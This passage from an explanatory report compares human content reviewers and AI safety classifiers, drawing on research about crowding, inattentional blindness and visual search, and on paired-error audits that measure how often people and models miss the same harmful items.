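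A reviewer with a full-size picture and enough time should therefore overcome most crowding. A grid of thumbnails can take this advantage away, because the reviewer sees most of the pictures from the corner of the eye. In a thumbnail 10 cm from where the reviewer is looking, objects must be roughly 3 to 5 cm apart to avoid crowding, which may be more than the width of the whole thumbnail. The reviewer has to look at each thumbnail in turn, but a grid may encourage people to take in a whole page at a glance. Designers can check a layout with a program such as *SideEye* (2017), which simulates what people see away from where they are looking.

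Short exposure has a similar effect. A reviewer who plays a video at high speed may have no time to look at a figure before the scene changes. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) predicts that people without time to search would perform much like the models, but did not test this.

Enlarging a picture can reduce crowding when the reviewer looks directly at a small figure. At the point of fixation the critical spacing is a small constant, so enlargement can move the neighbours beyond it. Enlargement also makes fine detail easier to see. If the reviewer keeps looking at the same spot, however, doubling the picture's size doubles both the distance between people and their distance from that spot, so by Bouma's law the crowding stays about the same.

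Cropping removes the neighbours and shows the reviewer where to look. But someone has to know where the harm is, and a classifier that missed the figure may not be able to locate it. The alternative is to cut every picture into pieces. Shi and colleagues worked out that this is safe for a model when no piece shows objects at a smaller scale than the whole picture did and neighbouring pieces overlap by the width of one object. When they cut pictures into quarters without any overlap, the edges sliced through 9% to 19% of the objects.

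Following the rule significantly raised the share of objects found in five of ten combinations of model and drawings, but used three to nine times as much input. The operator could run the classifier on the pieces first, leaving fewer misses for people to catch. Reviewers should still have access to the whole picture, because a piece may leave out a caption or another person that makes the scene harmful.

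An operator can test whether the screen is at fault by showing reviewers crowded pictures that the classifier missed in three forms: as thumbnails, at full size without a time limit, and cropped around the harmful part. Each reviewer should see a given picture in only one form, so memory doesn't help, and the set should include harmless crowded pictures to reveal false alarms. If reviewers recognise the harm at full size but not in the thumbnails, a larger display will solve the problem. If they need the crop, they can probably recognise the harm but don't find it in the full picture, because the search is too long or their attention is elsewhere. If even the crop doesn't help, the harm may be ambiguous or the reviewers may apply a different definition.

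### Looking at harm without noticing it

A good view doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will notice what is there. The psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small abnormal growths. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the final set of scans. Twenty of the radiologists missed it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at the gorilla, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of such experiments by Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024).

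The same can happen with findings that matter to patients. In another study in the review, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for nodules, and 33 of them did not report a large breast mass in the last scan. Hults and colleagues are cautious about calling this inattentional blindness, because the scan also showed swollen lymph nodes. A radiologist who noticed one of the two problems might have started looking for others, so the second would no longer have been unexpected.

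This distinction limits how far the gorilla experiment applies to content review. Someone who checks pictures for nudity expects nudity, so if they miss a nude figure in a crowd, the cause is probably crowding or an incomplete search. Inattentional blindness is a greater danger when the reviewer isn't looking for that kind of harm. For example, a person working through a queue of suspected nudity could look straight at a sign of self-harm and not notice it.

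Misses of this sort depend more on the reviewer's task than on how hard the picture is. They may differ from a classifier's misses, but they will tend to match if the reviewer and the classifier check for the same short list of harms. For example, if a reviewer's form lists only the categories in ShieldGemma 2's default policy, the reviewer may overlook a hateful slogan in the background that the classifier isn't instructed to find either.

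Telling people what to look for makes a large difference. Hults and colleagues cite a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions, in which radiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two others, told to look for that type of lesion, found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. No list can cover every kind of harm, however, so Hults and colleagues also suggest adding a second reader with different expectations or goals. Hiring for general ability is unlikely to help, because a meta-analysis found little connection between scores on standard cognitive tests and noticing unexpected objects.

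The wording of the question matters too, since people sometimes see more than they report. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) describes five experiments with about 25,000 people. In the first, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the last trial a red line also appeared. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 29% said no. These people then had to say which side the line had been on, and 64% chose correctly, while guessing would give 50%.

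In later experiments, some participants were shown no extra object, which let the researchers calculate a false-alarm rate. They found that people had a strict criterion for saying they had noticed something. Reviewers asked "Is anyone in this picture undressed, and where?" may therefore catch some harm they would miss if asked "Is anything wrong?" The gain may be modest, because most participants who denied seeing the line performed at or near chance. A more pointed question could also produce more false alarms.

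### Harmful sentences among harmless ones

Crowding is a visual effect, and applying it to the meaning of text is only an analogy. Letters crowd one another, which limits how fast people can read. But a harmful sentence in a long list of harmless ones is as easy to read as it would be alone, provided the reader looks at it. Bouma's law therefore gives no reason to expect people to do worse on longer lists the way Ghorbanpour and Fraser's language models did. People may instead miss a sentence because they skim, tire or lose track.

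Clutter in pictures and clutter in text can affect the same model differently. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that irrelevant text made the models' written reasoning longer, while irrelevant objects in a picture lowered accuracy without lengthening the reasoning. A remedy for cluttered pictures may therefore not work for long documents.

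Inattentional blindness carries over to text more directly, because researchers can test it there with the same method. In *Don't blink* (2021), Kates, Perche and colleagues gave physicians four written radiology reports to interpret. One report contained either a medical finding in the wrong place or a line from the television series *Doctor Who*. A moderation team could adapt this design by placing an unexpected kind of harmful sentence in an otherwise ordinary document. Each reviewer can be tested cleanly only once, because anyone who finds the first such sentence will start looking for more.

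## Comparing search difficulty for people and models

A reviewer who can easily recognise a nude figure still has to find it among everything else in the picture. Psychologists call this task visual search. To study it, they show people a display and ask whether it contains a particular item, the target. The other items are distractors, and the total number of items is the set size. Researchers have recently given the same tests to AI models, so we can compare what people and models find difficult.

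### What makes a search difficult

In a feature search, the target differs from every distractor in one simple respect, as a red letter does among black ones. The target seems to pop out, and people find it about as fast among 50 items as among five. In a conjunction search, only a combination of features sets the target apart. If the target is a red T and the distractors are red Ls and black Ts, neither the colour nor the letter is enough by itself to identify it.

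Reviewers face both kinds of search. A pool of blood on snow stands out by colour alone. Finding a child drinking beer at a family party is closer to a conjunction search. The picture may also show children with lemonade and adults with beer, so the reviewer has to check who is holding what.

Researchers usually measure the difficulty of a search by its slope, the time each extra item adds. In *Measuring the Performance of Attention Networks with the Dalhousie Computerized Attention Battery*, healthy adults searched displays of 6, 12 and 18 items. Each extra item added at most about 2 milliseconds to a feature search, but 46 to 51 milliseconds to a conjunction search. Going from 6 to 18 items therefore added about 0.015 seconds to the feature search and more than half a second to the conjunction search.

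A simple model shows how such slopes could arise. Suppose a person inspects the items one by one in random order, never inspects an item twice, and stops on finding the target. If each item takes b milliseconds and there are s items, the response times are:

time without a target = a₁ + b × s

time with a target = a₂ + b × s/2

Here a₁ and a₂ are the time taken by everything apart from the search, such as pressing a key. A person who finds the target has checked half the items on average, so the slope is half as steep as when the target is absent. If b is 50 milliseconds, 40 items add two seconds to a correct "no" and one second to a correct "yes".

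*Estimating stimulus-processing time via position slopes in visual search* gives these equations but calls their assumptions "certainly wrong", so a slope doesn't measure how long a person spends on each item. Wolfe (2016), in *Visual Search Revived*, agrees that a slope alone can't show whether people check items one at a time or all at once, but argues that slopes still help researchers understand how search works. In most difficult searches, people do take longer to be sure that a target is absent than to find one that is present, as the simple model predicts. A reviewer should therefore need more time to correctly pass a crowded picture than to correctly flag one.

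*Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes two theories that explain why some slopes are steeper than others. According to Anne Treisman's feature integration theory, people register simple features such as colour across a whole scene without attending to individual objects, but they need attention to join features. According to the guided search model, people also use what they know about the target to narrow the search. For example, someone looking for their parked red car only needs to check the red cars.

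According to *Visual search and real-image similarity*, John Duncan and Glyn Humphreys found that search also becomes harder as the target grows more similar to the distractors, and easier as the distractors grow more similar to one another. In *Classic Visual Search Effects in an Additional Singleton Task*, extra items slowed people much more when the distractors had different shapes than when they all had the same shape.

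These findings support the earlier guess that a nude figure would be easier to find in a uniformed choir than in a mixed crowd. On a busy beach, bare skin is everywhere and the swimwear varies, so both influences make the search harder. According to *Distractor Dwelling, Skipping, and Revisiting Determine Target Absent Performance*, search performance depends on how long people spend on each distractor as well as how many they check. A reviewer may dismiss someone in a winter coat at a glance but need longer to dismiss someone in a skin-coloured swimsuit.

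### Why models confuse features

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested four models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on both kinds of search. All four were perfect at feature search, even with 50 distractors. In conjunction search, their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell sharply as the number grew. The number of objects can't be the whole explanation, since the models handled just as many in feature search.

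Campbell and colleagues attribute the errors to the binding problem, the difficulty of tracking which features belong to which object. A model that represents "green" and "L" separately can handle combinations it has never seen. But when many objects share those features, it may attach a colour to the wrong shape. People make the same mistake when they have to answer quickly, and may report a red square in a picture that contains a green square and a red circle. With more time, they avoid it by attending to one object at a time.

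To test this explanation, Campbell and colleagues asked the models to describe scenes that varied in how easily features could be swapped between objects. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle can lead a model to report a yellow X. The models made the most errors in scenes with many such groups. They did better on a related task when the researchers split one picture into several. GPT-4v listed all the features correctly in 85% of the single pictures and 100% of the split ones. Cutting up a crowded picture may therefore help a classifier even without enlarging the pieces.

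A binding error can cause either a miss or a false alarm. In a picture of the family party, a model might detect children and beer but not whether any child has a beer. It could then pass a harmful picture or flag a harmless one.

### People and models on the same pictures

Campbell and colleagues compared their models with what psychologists already knew about people. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, tested people and models on the same pictures. They asked 1,250 people online whether a picture contained a plain yellow square, or a plain yellow cube if the scene was three-dimensional. The pictures had 4 to 256 items, and half contained the target. The distractors varied across nine conditions, each with a flat and a three-dimensional version.

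The researchers asked three lightweight Google models the same question: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B. The models had to answer without reasoning first. The table groups the nine conditions by what surrounded the target.

| Distractors | People | Models (average of three) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue shapes only | Very easy at any set size | Fewer than 5% errors at any set size |
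| Yellow circles, alone or with blue circles | Fairly easy | Few errors, but more in large three-dimensional scenes |
| Yellow squares with a texture | Moderately hard | Missed about half the targets at 256 items, with almost no false alarms |
| Yellow circles and blue squares | Moderately hard | Missed at most 9% of targets, but gave false alarms on more than half the pictures without one at 256 items |
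| Yellow circles, blue squares and blue circles | Easier than the row above | Harder than the row above; mostly answered "present" |
| Yellow circles, blue squares and textured yellow squares | Hardest | Missed up to 79% of targets in three-dimensional scenes, with almost no false alarms |

Zhang and colleagues then ranked the 18 combinations of condition and version by error rate, once for people and once for models. The rank correlation (ρ) was 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order. The models' error rates matched people's response times even more closely (ρ = 0.91). The kinds of picture that slow people down are therefore largely the kinds that these models get wrong.

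The correlation doesn't show that people and models miss the same pictures, partly because the error rates combine misses with false alarms. People made more misses than false alarms in these tests. In the largest displays, the models missed few targets among yellow circles and blue squares but reported many that weren't there. Both had trouble with these pictures, but the models would have caught most of the targets that people missed.

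The models' swings between "present" and "absent" also suggest that their criterion changed greatly between kinds of picture. Among textured squares, they missed half the targets in the largest displays. If their false-alarm rate was 1%, their d′ was about 2.3, and a cut-off midway between the curves would have reduced misses to about 12% but raised false alarms to about 12%. This estimate is rough because it treats the average of three models as a single observer. Still, an operator might recover some such misses by lowering the classifier's cut-off for crowded pictures.

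The other problem is that the correlation compares averages for whole groups of pictures. Suppose people and a model each miss the target in 5 of 25 pictures. Whether they miss the same five or have no misses in common, the averages and the correlation will be the same. Researchers can only tell these cases apart by comparing the errors picture by picture, as the studies in the next section do.

Zhang and colleagues' data give some reason to expect differences within a group. People did best when the target was near the centre of the screen and tended to do worse when it was on the left, whereas its position made almost no difference to the models. The researchers also looked at 126 sets of 25 pictures with a target, with the pictures in each set sharing the same condition, version and set size. People missed at least some targets in every set, but the models missed none in 71 of the sets,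 where they would have caught everything that people missed.

People found the search easier when the researchers replaced some of the yellow circles and blue squares with blue circles, probably because they could ignore everything blue. In a display of 128 items, the replacement cut the number of yellow items to check from 65 to 43. The models couldn't use color this way, and they did worse with the extra kind of distractor. Reviewers who know which feature to look for may therefore handle some mixed sets of items that confuse a light classifier.

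### Stronger models make fewer search errors

These were cheap models from a single company, and they answered without reasoning. Farahnaz Wick's *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) compares weaker and stronger models on the same displays. Each model had to say whether a picture contained a red T. In the feature search, all the other letters were black Ts, and in the conjunction search, they were red Ls and black Ts. Every model was perfect at the feature search. The table shows each model's accuracy in the conjunction search at the largest set size, 32 letters.

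| Model | Correct answers at 32 letters |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

Half the displays contained the target, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. But the models' false-alarm rates were close to zero, so GPT-4o was not guessing. It must have answered "no" almost every time and missed nearly all the targets. A classifier that behaved this way would rarely flag harmless pictures, but it would miss almost all the harm in crowded ones.

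The results for the stronger models are encouraging but come from few trials. A score of 98% means one error in 50 displays, 25 of which had a target. If that error was a miss, the true miss rate could be from about 1% to 20%. The displays also showed simple letters on a white background.

Still, we have other reasons to think that developers can remove this blind spot. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) trained models to write down the coordinates of each object in turn before answering, which eliminated the binding errors in their tests. They also found that in Molmo, a model already trained to point, internal attention moved from one object to the next. When they replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model became more likely to write the second object's coordinates. Pointing had apparently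 given it a way to search one object at a time, much as people do.

Training on examples can help too, although the benefit may be narrow. Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, trained GPT-4o to find a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s, with all the digits in the same colour. A hundred examples improved its accuracy substantially, even in displays larger than any in the training set. It also got better at finding a T among Ls, but not at finding a digit of a particular colour among digits of two colours.

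A stronger classifier should therefore lose much of this blind spot, leaving fewer misses for reviewers to catch. But an operator that checks millions of pictures a day may choose a lightweight, fast model because it costs less, and that model may still have the blind spot.

Stronger models can also fail where people have no difficulty. People immediately notice a tilted bar when all the other bars are vertical, so they can easily tell when no tilted bar is there. In Wick's test, Claude Opus 4.8 reported a tilted bar in 49 of 100 displays that contained only vertical bars. A person reviewing the flagged items could easily correct these false alarms.

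### People need time to search

Wick compared the models with a public set of 75,910 human trials in which each display stayed on the screen until the person answered. People were right about 98% of the time in both kinds of search, and larger conjunction displays mainly made them slower. Each extra item added 9.2 milliseconds to the response time when the target was present and 25.7 when it was absent. People and models saw different displays, so the comparison shows a similar pattern of difficulty, not an exact match.

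GPT-5.5's hidden reasoning, used here as a measure of effort, also got longer as displays got larger. It grew by about five tokens per extra item when the target was present and only about three when it was absent, the opposite of the human pattern. Wick suggests that the models may reason mainly to confirm a target they have already found, rather than to check every item before answering "no". This could matter for a safety classifier, which misses a target when it wrongly answers "no".

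People's high accuracy depends on having enough time. Burden and colleagues showed people a display for three seconds and asked which quarter of it contained the target digit, so guessing would give 25%. People were right 98% of the time when the target had a colour of its own, 69% when they had to look for a combination of colour and shape, and 64% when all the digits had the same colour. Accuracy fell as the number of distractors grew, up to a maximum of 99. The researchers didn't test the same displays without a time limit, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to the limit.

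The pattern of errors suggests that people ran out of time. In the search for colour and shape together, they were right only 54% of the time when the target was in the bottom right quarter, which Burden and colleagues think people searched last. Rushed reviewers might therefore miss harm in the part of a picture they search last. Zhang and colleagues' models had no such weak area, so a rushed reviewer and a classifier might both miss harm in many crowded pictures, but not always the same ones. They would still miss harm in the same pictures more often than if their errors were independent, as in the earlier example of plain and crowded photographs.

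Taking time also gives people an advantage in tasks other than search. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, asked people and four models to find the odd one out among six geometric figures. Across 37 geometric concepts, the models tended to do worse on those that took people longer (r = −0.73). In a counting task, people slowed down when the shapes overlapped and lost only a little accuracy, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. A reviewer who has to decide at a glance would lose much of this advantage over a classifier.

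Extra time may not help a reviewer who has stopped looking. Wick notes that people who have found one target often overlook others, both in the laboratory and in radiology and baggage screening. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no sign of this when they counted up to four Ts among Ls, and were right 97% and 99% of the time. Wick did not give people the same task, but a reviewer who finds a minor violation in a picture might miss a more serious one that a strong classifier would catch. A review form could therefore ask for every violation, not only the first.

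### Difficult decisions about text

In text, a decision can be difficult even when it involves no search. Thomas Davidson's *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* tests whether the same decisions are hard for people and for reasoning models. In the experiment, 1,854 US adults each judged which post in each of 15 pairs of invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The posts varied in the slur they contained, if any, and in details such as the topic, the author's apparent race and gender, and the replies. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs.

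Davidson made some decisions harder by putting the same slur in both posts, so that people had to weigh the other details. People took 31% longer on these pairs than on the rest, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning, depending on the model. People also took 26% to 39% longer on the fifth of pairs where a model wrote the most reasoning than on the fifth where it wrote the least.

For single decisions, the correlation between a person's time and a model's reasoning was 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged each of the 28 combinations of slurs. Random variation in how long people take explains part of the gap. Davidson estimates that even a measure that captured the main effects of everything he varied would correlate at only about 0.26 with single response times. But the gap also shows why a high correlation between groups, like the one Zhang and colleagues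 found, is little guide to individual items.

An operator could use the length of a model's reasoning to identify the kinds of posts that need more of a reviewer's time. Reasoning length can't show whether a reviewer would repeat the model's mistakes, because the experiment had no correct answers. On the fifth of pairs where a model reasoned most, it chose the same post as the person only 51% to 63% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Where it reasoned least, they agreed 75% to 95% of the time. Two people might have disagreed as often as the model and the person did, but only one person judged each pair.

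Claude Opus 4.8 hardly reasoned at all about the displays of vertical bars that it got wrong, so short reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Sending reviewers only the items with long reasoning would therefore have the same drawback as sending them only uncertain ones.

### How long reviewers have for each item

People can outperform a weak classifier on crowded pictures only if their job gives them time to search. Davidson's participants took a median of 11.4 seconds per pair of short posts. They were members of the public with no daily quota, and they compared two posts instead of judging one, so the figure doesn't measure how long working moderators have for each item. None of the search experiments tested moderators at work either.

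An operator can measure this in its own review tool by recording when a reviewer opens each item and when they decide. If reviewers search properly, they should take longer over crowded pictures than plain ones, and longest over the crowded pictures they pass. If they pass crowded pictures as quickly as plain ones, they are probably not checking everyone in them. A strict quota can cause this, but reviewers can also give up sooner because harm is rare.

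Reviewers can catch more in the same total time if they can spend longer on crowded pictures than on plain ones. Suppose a queue has 900 plain pictures that need 5 seconds each and 100 crowded ones that need 15. The whole queue takes 6,000 seconds, an average of 6 per picture. If the operator limits every picture to 6 seconds, reviewers will have a second to spare on each plain picture but less than half the time they need for each crowded one. They would miss more in the crowded pictures, which a light classifier is also most likely to get wrong.

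## Measuring how often people and classifiers miss the same items

People and models can do poorly on the same groups of pictures but miss different pictures within each group. To learn how many of a classifier's misses a reviewer will repeat, an operator has to test both on the same items and count the ones both get wrong.

### The paired-error audit

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, describe such a count for hospitals that want a language model to check doctors' diagnoses. The hospital collects a set of cases and decides in advance how to establish the correct answer for each. Doctors record their diagnosis and plan before they see any output from the model. The hospital then runs the model on the same information, in the exact version it intends to use. Assessors score both answers and sort the cases into four cells. Amoei and colleagues illustrate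 this with invented figures for 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Doctor wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The double-fault rate is the share of cases that both get wrong, here 1.5%. To judge whether that is high, the hospital compares it with the rate expected if the errors were independent. The doctors are wrong in 9.5% of cases (8.0% + 1.5%) and the model in 7.5%, so the expected rate is 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71%. The observed rate is 2.1 times that. The doctors are wrong in 20% of the cases the model gets wrong, compared with 9.5% of all cases.

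Amoei and colleagues also recommend reporting a correlation coefficient, but this number can make a large overlap look small when errors are rare. It is only 0.10 for the four cells above, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the doctor and model fail on exactly the same cases.

An operator can run the same audit on a safety classifier with the roles reversed. In the hospital, the model checks the doctor, but here human reviewers check the classifier, so the useful cases are those where only the classifier is wrong, rather than only the doctor.

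The operator should also fill the table with harmful items only and put false alarms in a separate table. Suppose 5% of items are harmful, and the classifier and the reviewer each get 20% of harmful items and 1% of harmless ones wrong, independently of each other. If the operator puts all the items in one table, it will show 0.21% shared errors against an expected 0.04%. The errors would look closely related only because harmful items are harder for both.

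Amoei and colleagues advise hospitals to set their limits before the audit, with a stricter one for cases that could cause serious harm, and to break down the results by type of case. They also advise repeating the audit with doctors using the model, because people may stop judging independently once they see a machine's answer.

### How many items an audit needs

Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a model if the double-fault rate is more than 1.2 times what independence predicts. A thousand cases are far too few to apply this rule. With the error rates above, a doctor and a model whose errors are independent would share about seven errors in 1,000 cases. The pair passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval is below the limit, which requires two shared errors or fewer. An independent pair would therefore pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with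 20,000.

The numbers are so large because the audit is meant to show that two sets of errors are almost unrelated. An operator can usually settle for the simpler question of what share of the classifier's misses reviewers would catch. If reviewers miss 30% of a random sample of 200 known misses, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points.

Adding 200 harmful items that the classifier caught would show whether its misses are unusually hard for people. If reviewers miss 9% of these and 30% of the items the classifier missed, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Reviewers should see both sets without the classifier's verdicts and mixed with harmless items, or they will soon learn to report everything.

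Most of the effort goes into finding the misses, because random sampling turns up so few. Studying severe but rare harms requires even larger samples. An outcome that occurs in 1% of cases will appear about ten times in a sample of 1,000, which Amoei and colleagues consider enough to detect a problem but not to measure its rate precisely.

### Why independent work doesn't produce independent errors

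Software engineers once hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. They assumed that the versions would fail independently because different teams had written them.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption by having 27 students at two American universities each write their own version of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another, then ran every version on a million random tests.

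Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of tests. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would lead us to expect two or more programs to fail together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

Some of the students made the same mistake. For example, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student overlooked one possible arrangement of the points. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on every test where the second did.

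However, programs that make the same mistake don't always fail the same tests. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases. Each failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, but two or more of them failed together on only eight tests. Amoei and colleagues similarly warn that although doctors and language models both show anchoring, the tendency to stick to a first impression, they may show it on different cases.

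Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out why separate programs fail together. They gave each input a difficulty, θ, which is the share of all the programs that such programmers might write that would fail on it. If an operator picks two of these programs at random, the probability that both fail on a given input is θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

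P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so two programs from the same pool then fail together more often, on average, than independence predicts. The same reasoning applies to two reviewers from the same team.

A reviewer and a classifier differ more than two programs by similar students. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to versions that teams build by different methods. Each item then has one difficulty for the classifier and another for people:

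P(both miss) = classifier's miss rate × people's miss rate + covariance of the two difficulties

Strigini and colleagues used this covariance for breast-cancer screening. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that, because the covariance can be negative, a pair built by different methods need not fail together more often than it would if the failures were independent.

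### An example with plain and crowded pictures

The earlier example of plain and crowded photographs can also show where the overlap comes from. Here crowded pictures are more common, and misses are again independent within each kind:

| | Plain | Crowded | All harmful pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful pictures | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Classifier misses | 5% | 50% | 14% |
| Reviewer misses | 5% | 40% | 12% |
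| Both miss | 0.25% | 20% | 4.2% |

The classifier misses 14% of harmful pictures and reviewers miss 12%. If these misses were independent, 1.7% of harmful pictures (0.14 × 0.12) would get past both, but 4.2% do. Reviewers therefore miss 30% (4.2 / 14) of the harmful pictures that the classifier misses.

The difference of 2.5 percentage points is the covariance. With two kinds of picture, it is the product of the two shares and the two gaps in miss rate:

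0.8 × 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.05) × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.025

If better displays and more time let reviewers do as well on crowded pictures as on plain ones, the last factor would be zero, and so would the covariance. The conditional miss rate would fall to 5% even if the classifier didn't improve. Crowded pictures are a fifth of the harm in this example but account for 95% of the shared misses.

Adding a second reviewer with the same weakness would help less than the overall miss rates suggest. Multiplying all three rates predicts that 0.2% of harmful pictures would get past the classifier and both reviewers, but doing the calculation separately for each kind of picture gives 1.6%.

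An operator can use the same calculation to look for causes by applying it separately to plain and crowded pictures. If the overlap within each group matches the product of that group's miss rates, crowding explains the overlap. If it is still higher, the pictures may also differ in some other way that affects both the classifier and people, or the reviewers may have learned the classifier's verdicts.

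### People and models judging the same photographs

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested people and AI models on the same set of photographs, of the kind customers submit in disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. They collected 200 genuine photographs and had six image generators each imitate all of them, producing 1,200 fakes. The 136 participants, who had no forensic training, each judged ten genuine photographs and ten fakes. Four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B) judged all 1,400 pictures.

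Detecting a fake is a different task from detecting harm, but the study allows the kind of comparison an operator needs. People missed 35% of the fakes and the models missed 56% on average. The generator made a large difference to both:

| Image generator | Fakes people missed | Fakes models missed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 52% | 94% |
| Flux-2-Max | 49% | 80% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 48% | 85% |
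| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 38% | 60% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 17% | 14% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 7% | 2% |

The two columns rank the generators in almost the same order, which reflects the shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee describe. Even if people's and models' misses were independent within each generator, an average person would miss 46% of the fakes that an average model missed, compared with 35% of all fakes.

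Tan and colleagues describe human and model errors as largely uncorrelated. They recorded whether people and each model were right about each picture, and found correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between people and individual models, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models.

The human figures probably understate the overlap. On average, fewer than two participants judged each fake that anyone saw, so one lucky or careless answer could determine the human result for that image. Such random variation weakens correlations. The calculation also included the genuine photographs, on which the models made no errors.

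The error counts suggest considerable overlap between the pictures that people and models get wrong. Both were wrong on 15.2% of the pictures. People were right on another 18.8% where most models were wrong, and models were right on another 10.4% where most people were wrong. If all three percentages refer to the same set of pictures, people were wrong on 45% of the pictures that models got wrong, compared with 26% of all pictures. If the errors were independent, both would be expected to be wrong on 8.7% of the pictures.

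People also called 36% of the genuine photographs fake. Someone who labelled 36% of pictures fake at random would catch 36% of the models' misses. On the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, people did only about 13 percentage points better than that. A low conditional miss rate is therefore reassuring only if the reviewers' false-alarm rate is also low.

The models, by contrast, called a picture fake only on very strong evidence. When Tan and colleagues used the models' stated confidence to rank the pictures, Gemini 3 Flash placed a fake above a genuine photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. A lower cut-off might therefore catch some of the fakes it missed without human help, though it would also produce some false alarms. Lowering the cut-off would also change which misses remain for people to catch, so an operator should set it before an audit and repeat the audit if it changes.

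Some differences between people and models had little to do with the cut-off. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models confidently called it genuine, but a participant objected that nobody would serve the two together. People called half of the genuine receipts fake, often because of ordinary creases and warped paper. Gemini 3 Flash, however, did better on receipts than on anything else.

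Participants may have missed some items because the website showed each picture at a height of 280 to 450 pixels and didn't let them zoom in. Tan and colleagues chose these limits to imitate the websites where people settle such disputes, but reviewers with a larger display might miss fewer of the items that the models miss.

### Different wrong answers or different cases

Medical studies offer larger samples. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), physicians and five language models from 2023 and 2024 listed possible diagnoses for 2,133 written cases. Groups that combined physicians and models were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models. Zöller and colleagues attribute this to physicians and models making different kinds of errors.

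People and models can differ in which items they get wrong, or in which wrong answer they give on the same item. When a physician and a model both put a wrong diagnosis first, they named the same one less often than two models did. Wrong answers that differ from one another are easy to outvote. But a classifier that labels items as allowed or harmful has only one possible wrong answer for a harmful item, so the only difference that can help an operator is in which items people and the classifier get wrong.

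By that measure, the errors in this study overlapped more than they would have if they were independent. Individual physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49% of all cases, but in 62% to 70% of the cases where a given model had left it off. Groups of five physicians missed 22% of all the diagnoses, but 35% to 45% of those a model missed. Adding a group of five still helped a great deal, since it supplied more than half of the diagnoses a model missed, but multiplying the miss rates would have exaggerated the benefit.

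Results from newer systems suggest a similar pattern, though the sample is smaller. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), five AI systems diagnosed 150 primary-care cases, and all five were wrong on eight of them. On seven of those eight, every physician who answered was also wrong, although physicians were right more than half the time overall. These eight cases are an extreme selection, because a case that all five systems get wrong is likely to be unusually hard. The official answer could also be wrong or too narrow, so when every person and every model disagrees with it, the operator should check that answer first.

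In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) studied how AI models perform on cancers that people missed. They used 729 cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Experts reviewed each woman's earlier mammograms, which both radiologists had reported as normal, and judged that the radiologists had missed a visible cancer in about a quarter of cases.

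One model missed 17% of the cancers that two people had missed and 10% of the others. A second missed 20% and 13%. Both models also did worse when two radiologists who knew that a cancer was present disagreed about its exact location. Cancers that were hard for people were therefore somewhat harder for the models, but the models still detected about 80% of those that two people had missed.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that an added model could find most such cancers in practice. That may be too optimistic, because they don't make clear whether the models read the earlier mammograms, where the radiologists had missed the cancer, or the later ones, where it was probably larger.

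### A second model or a second person

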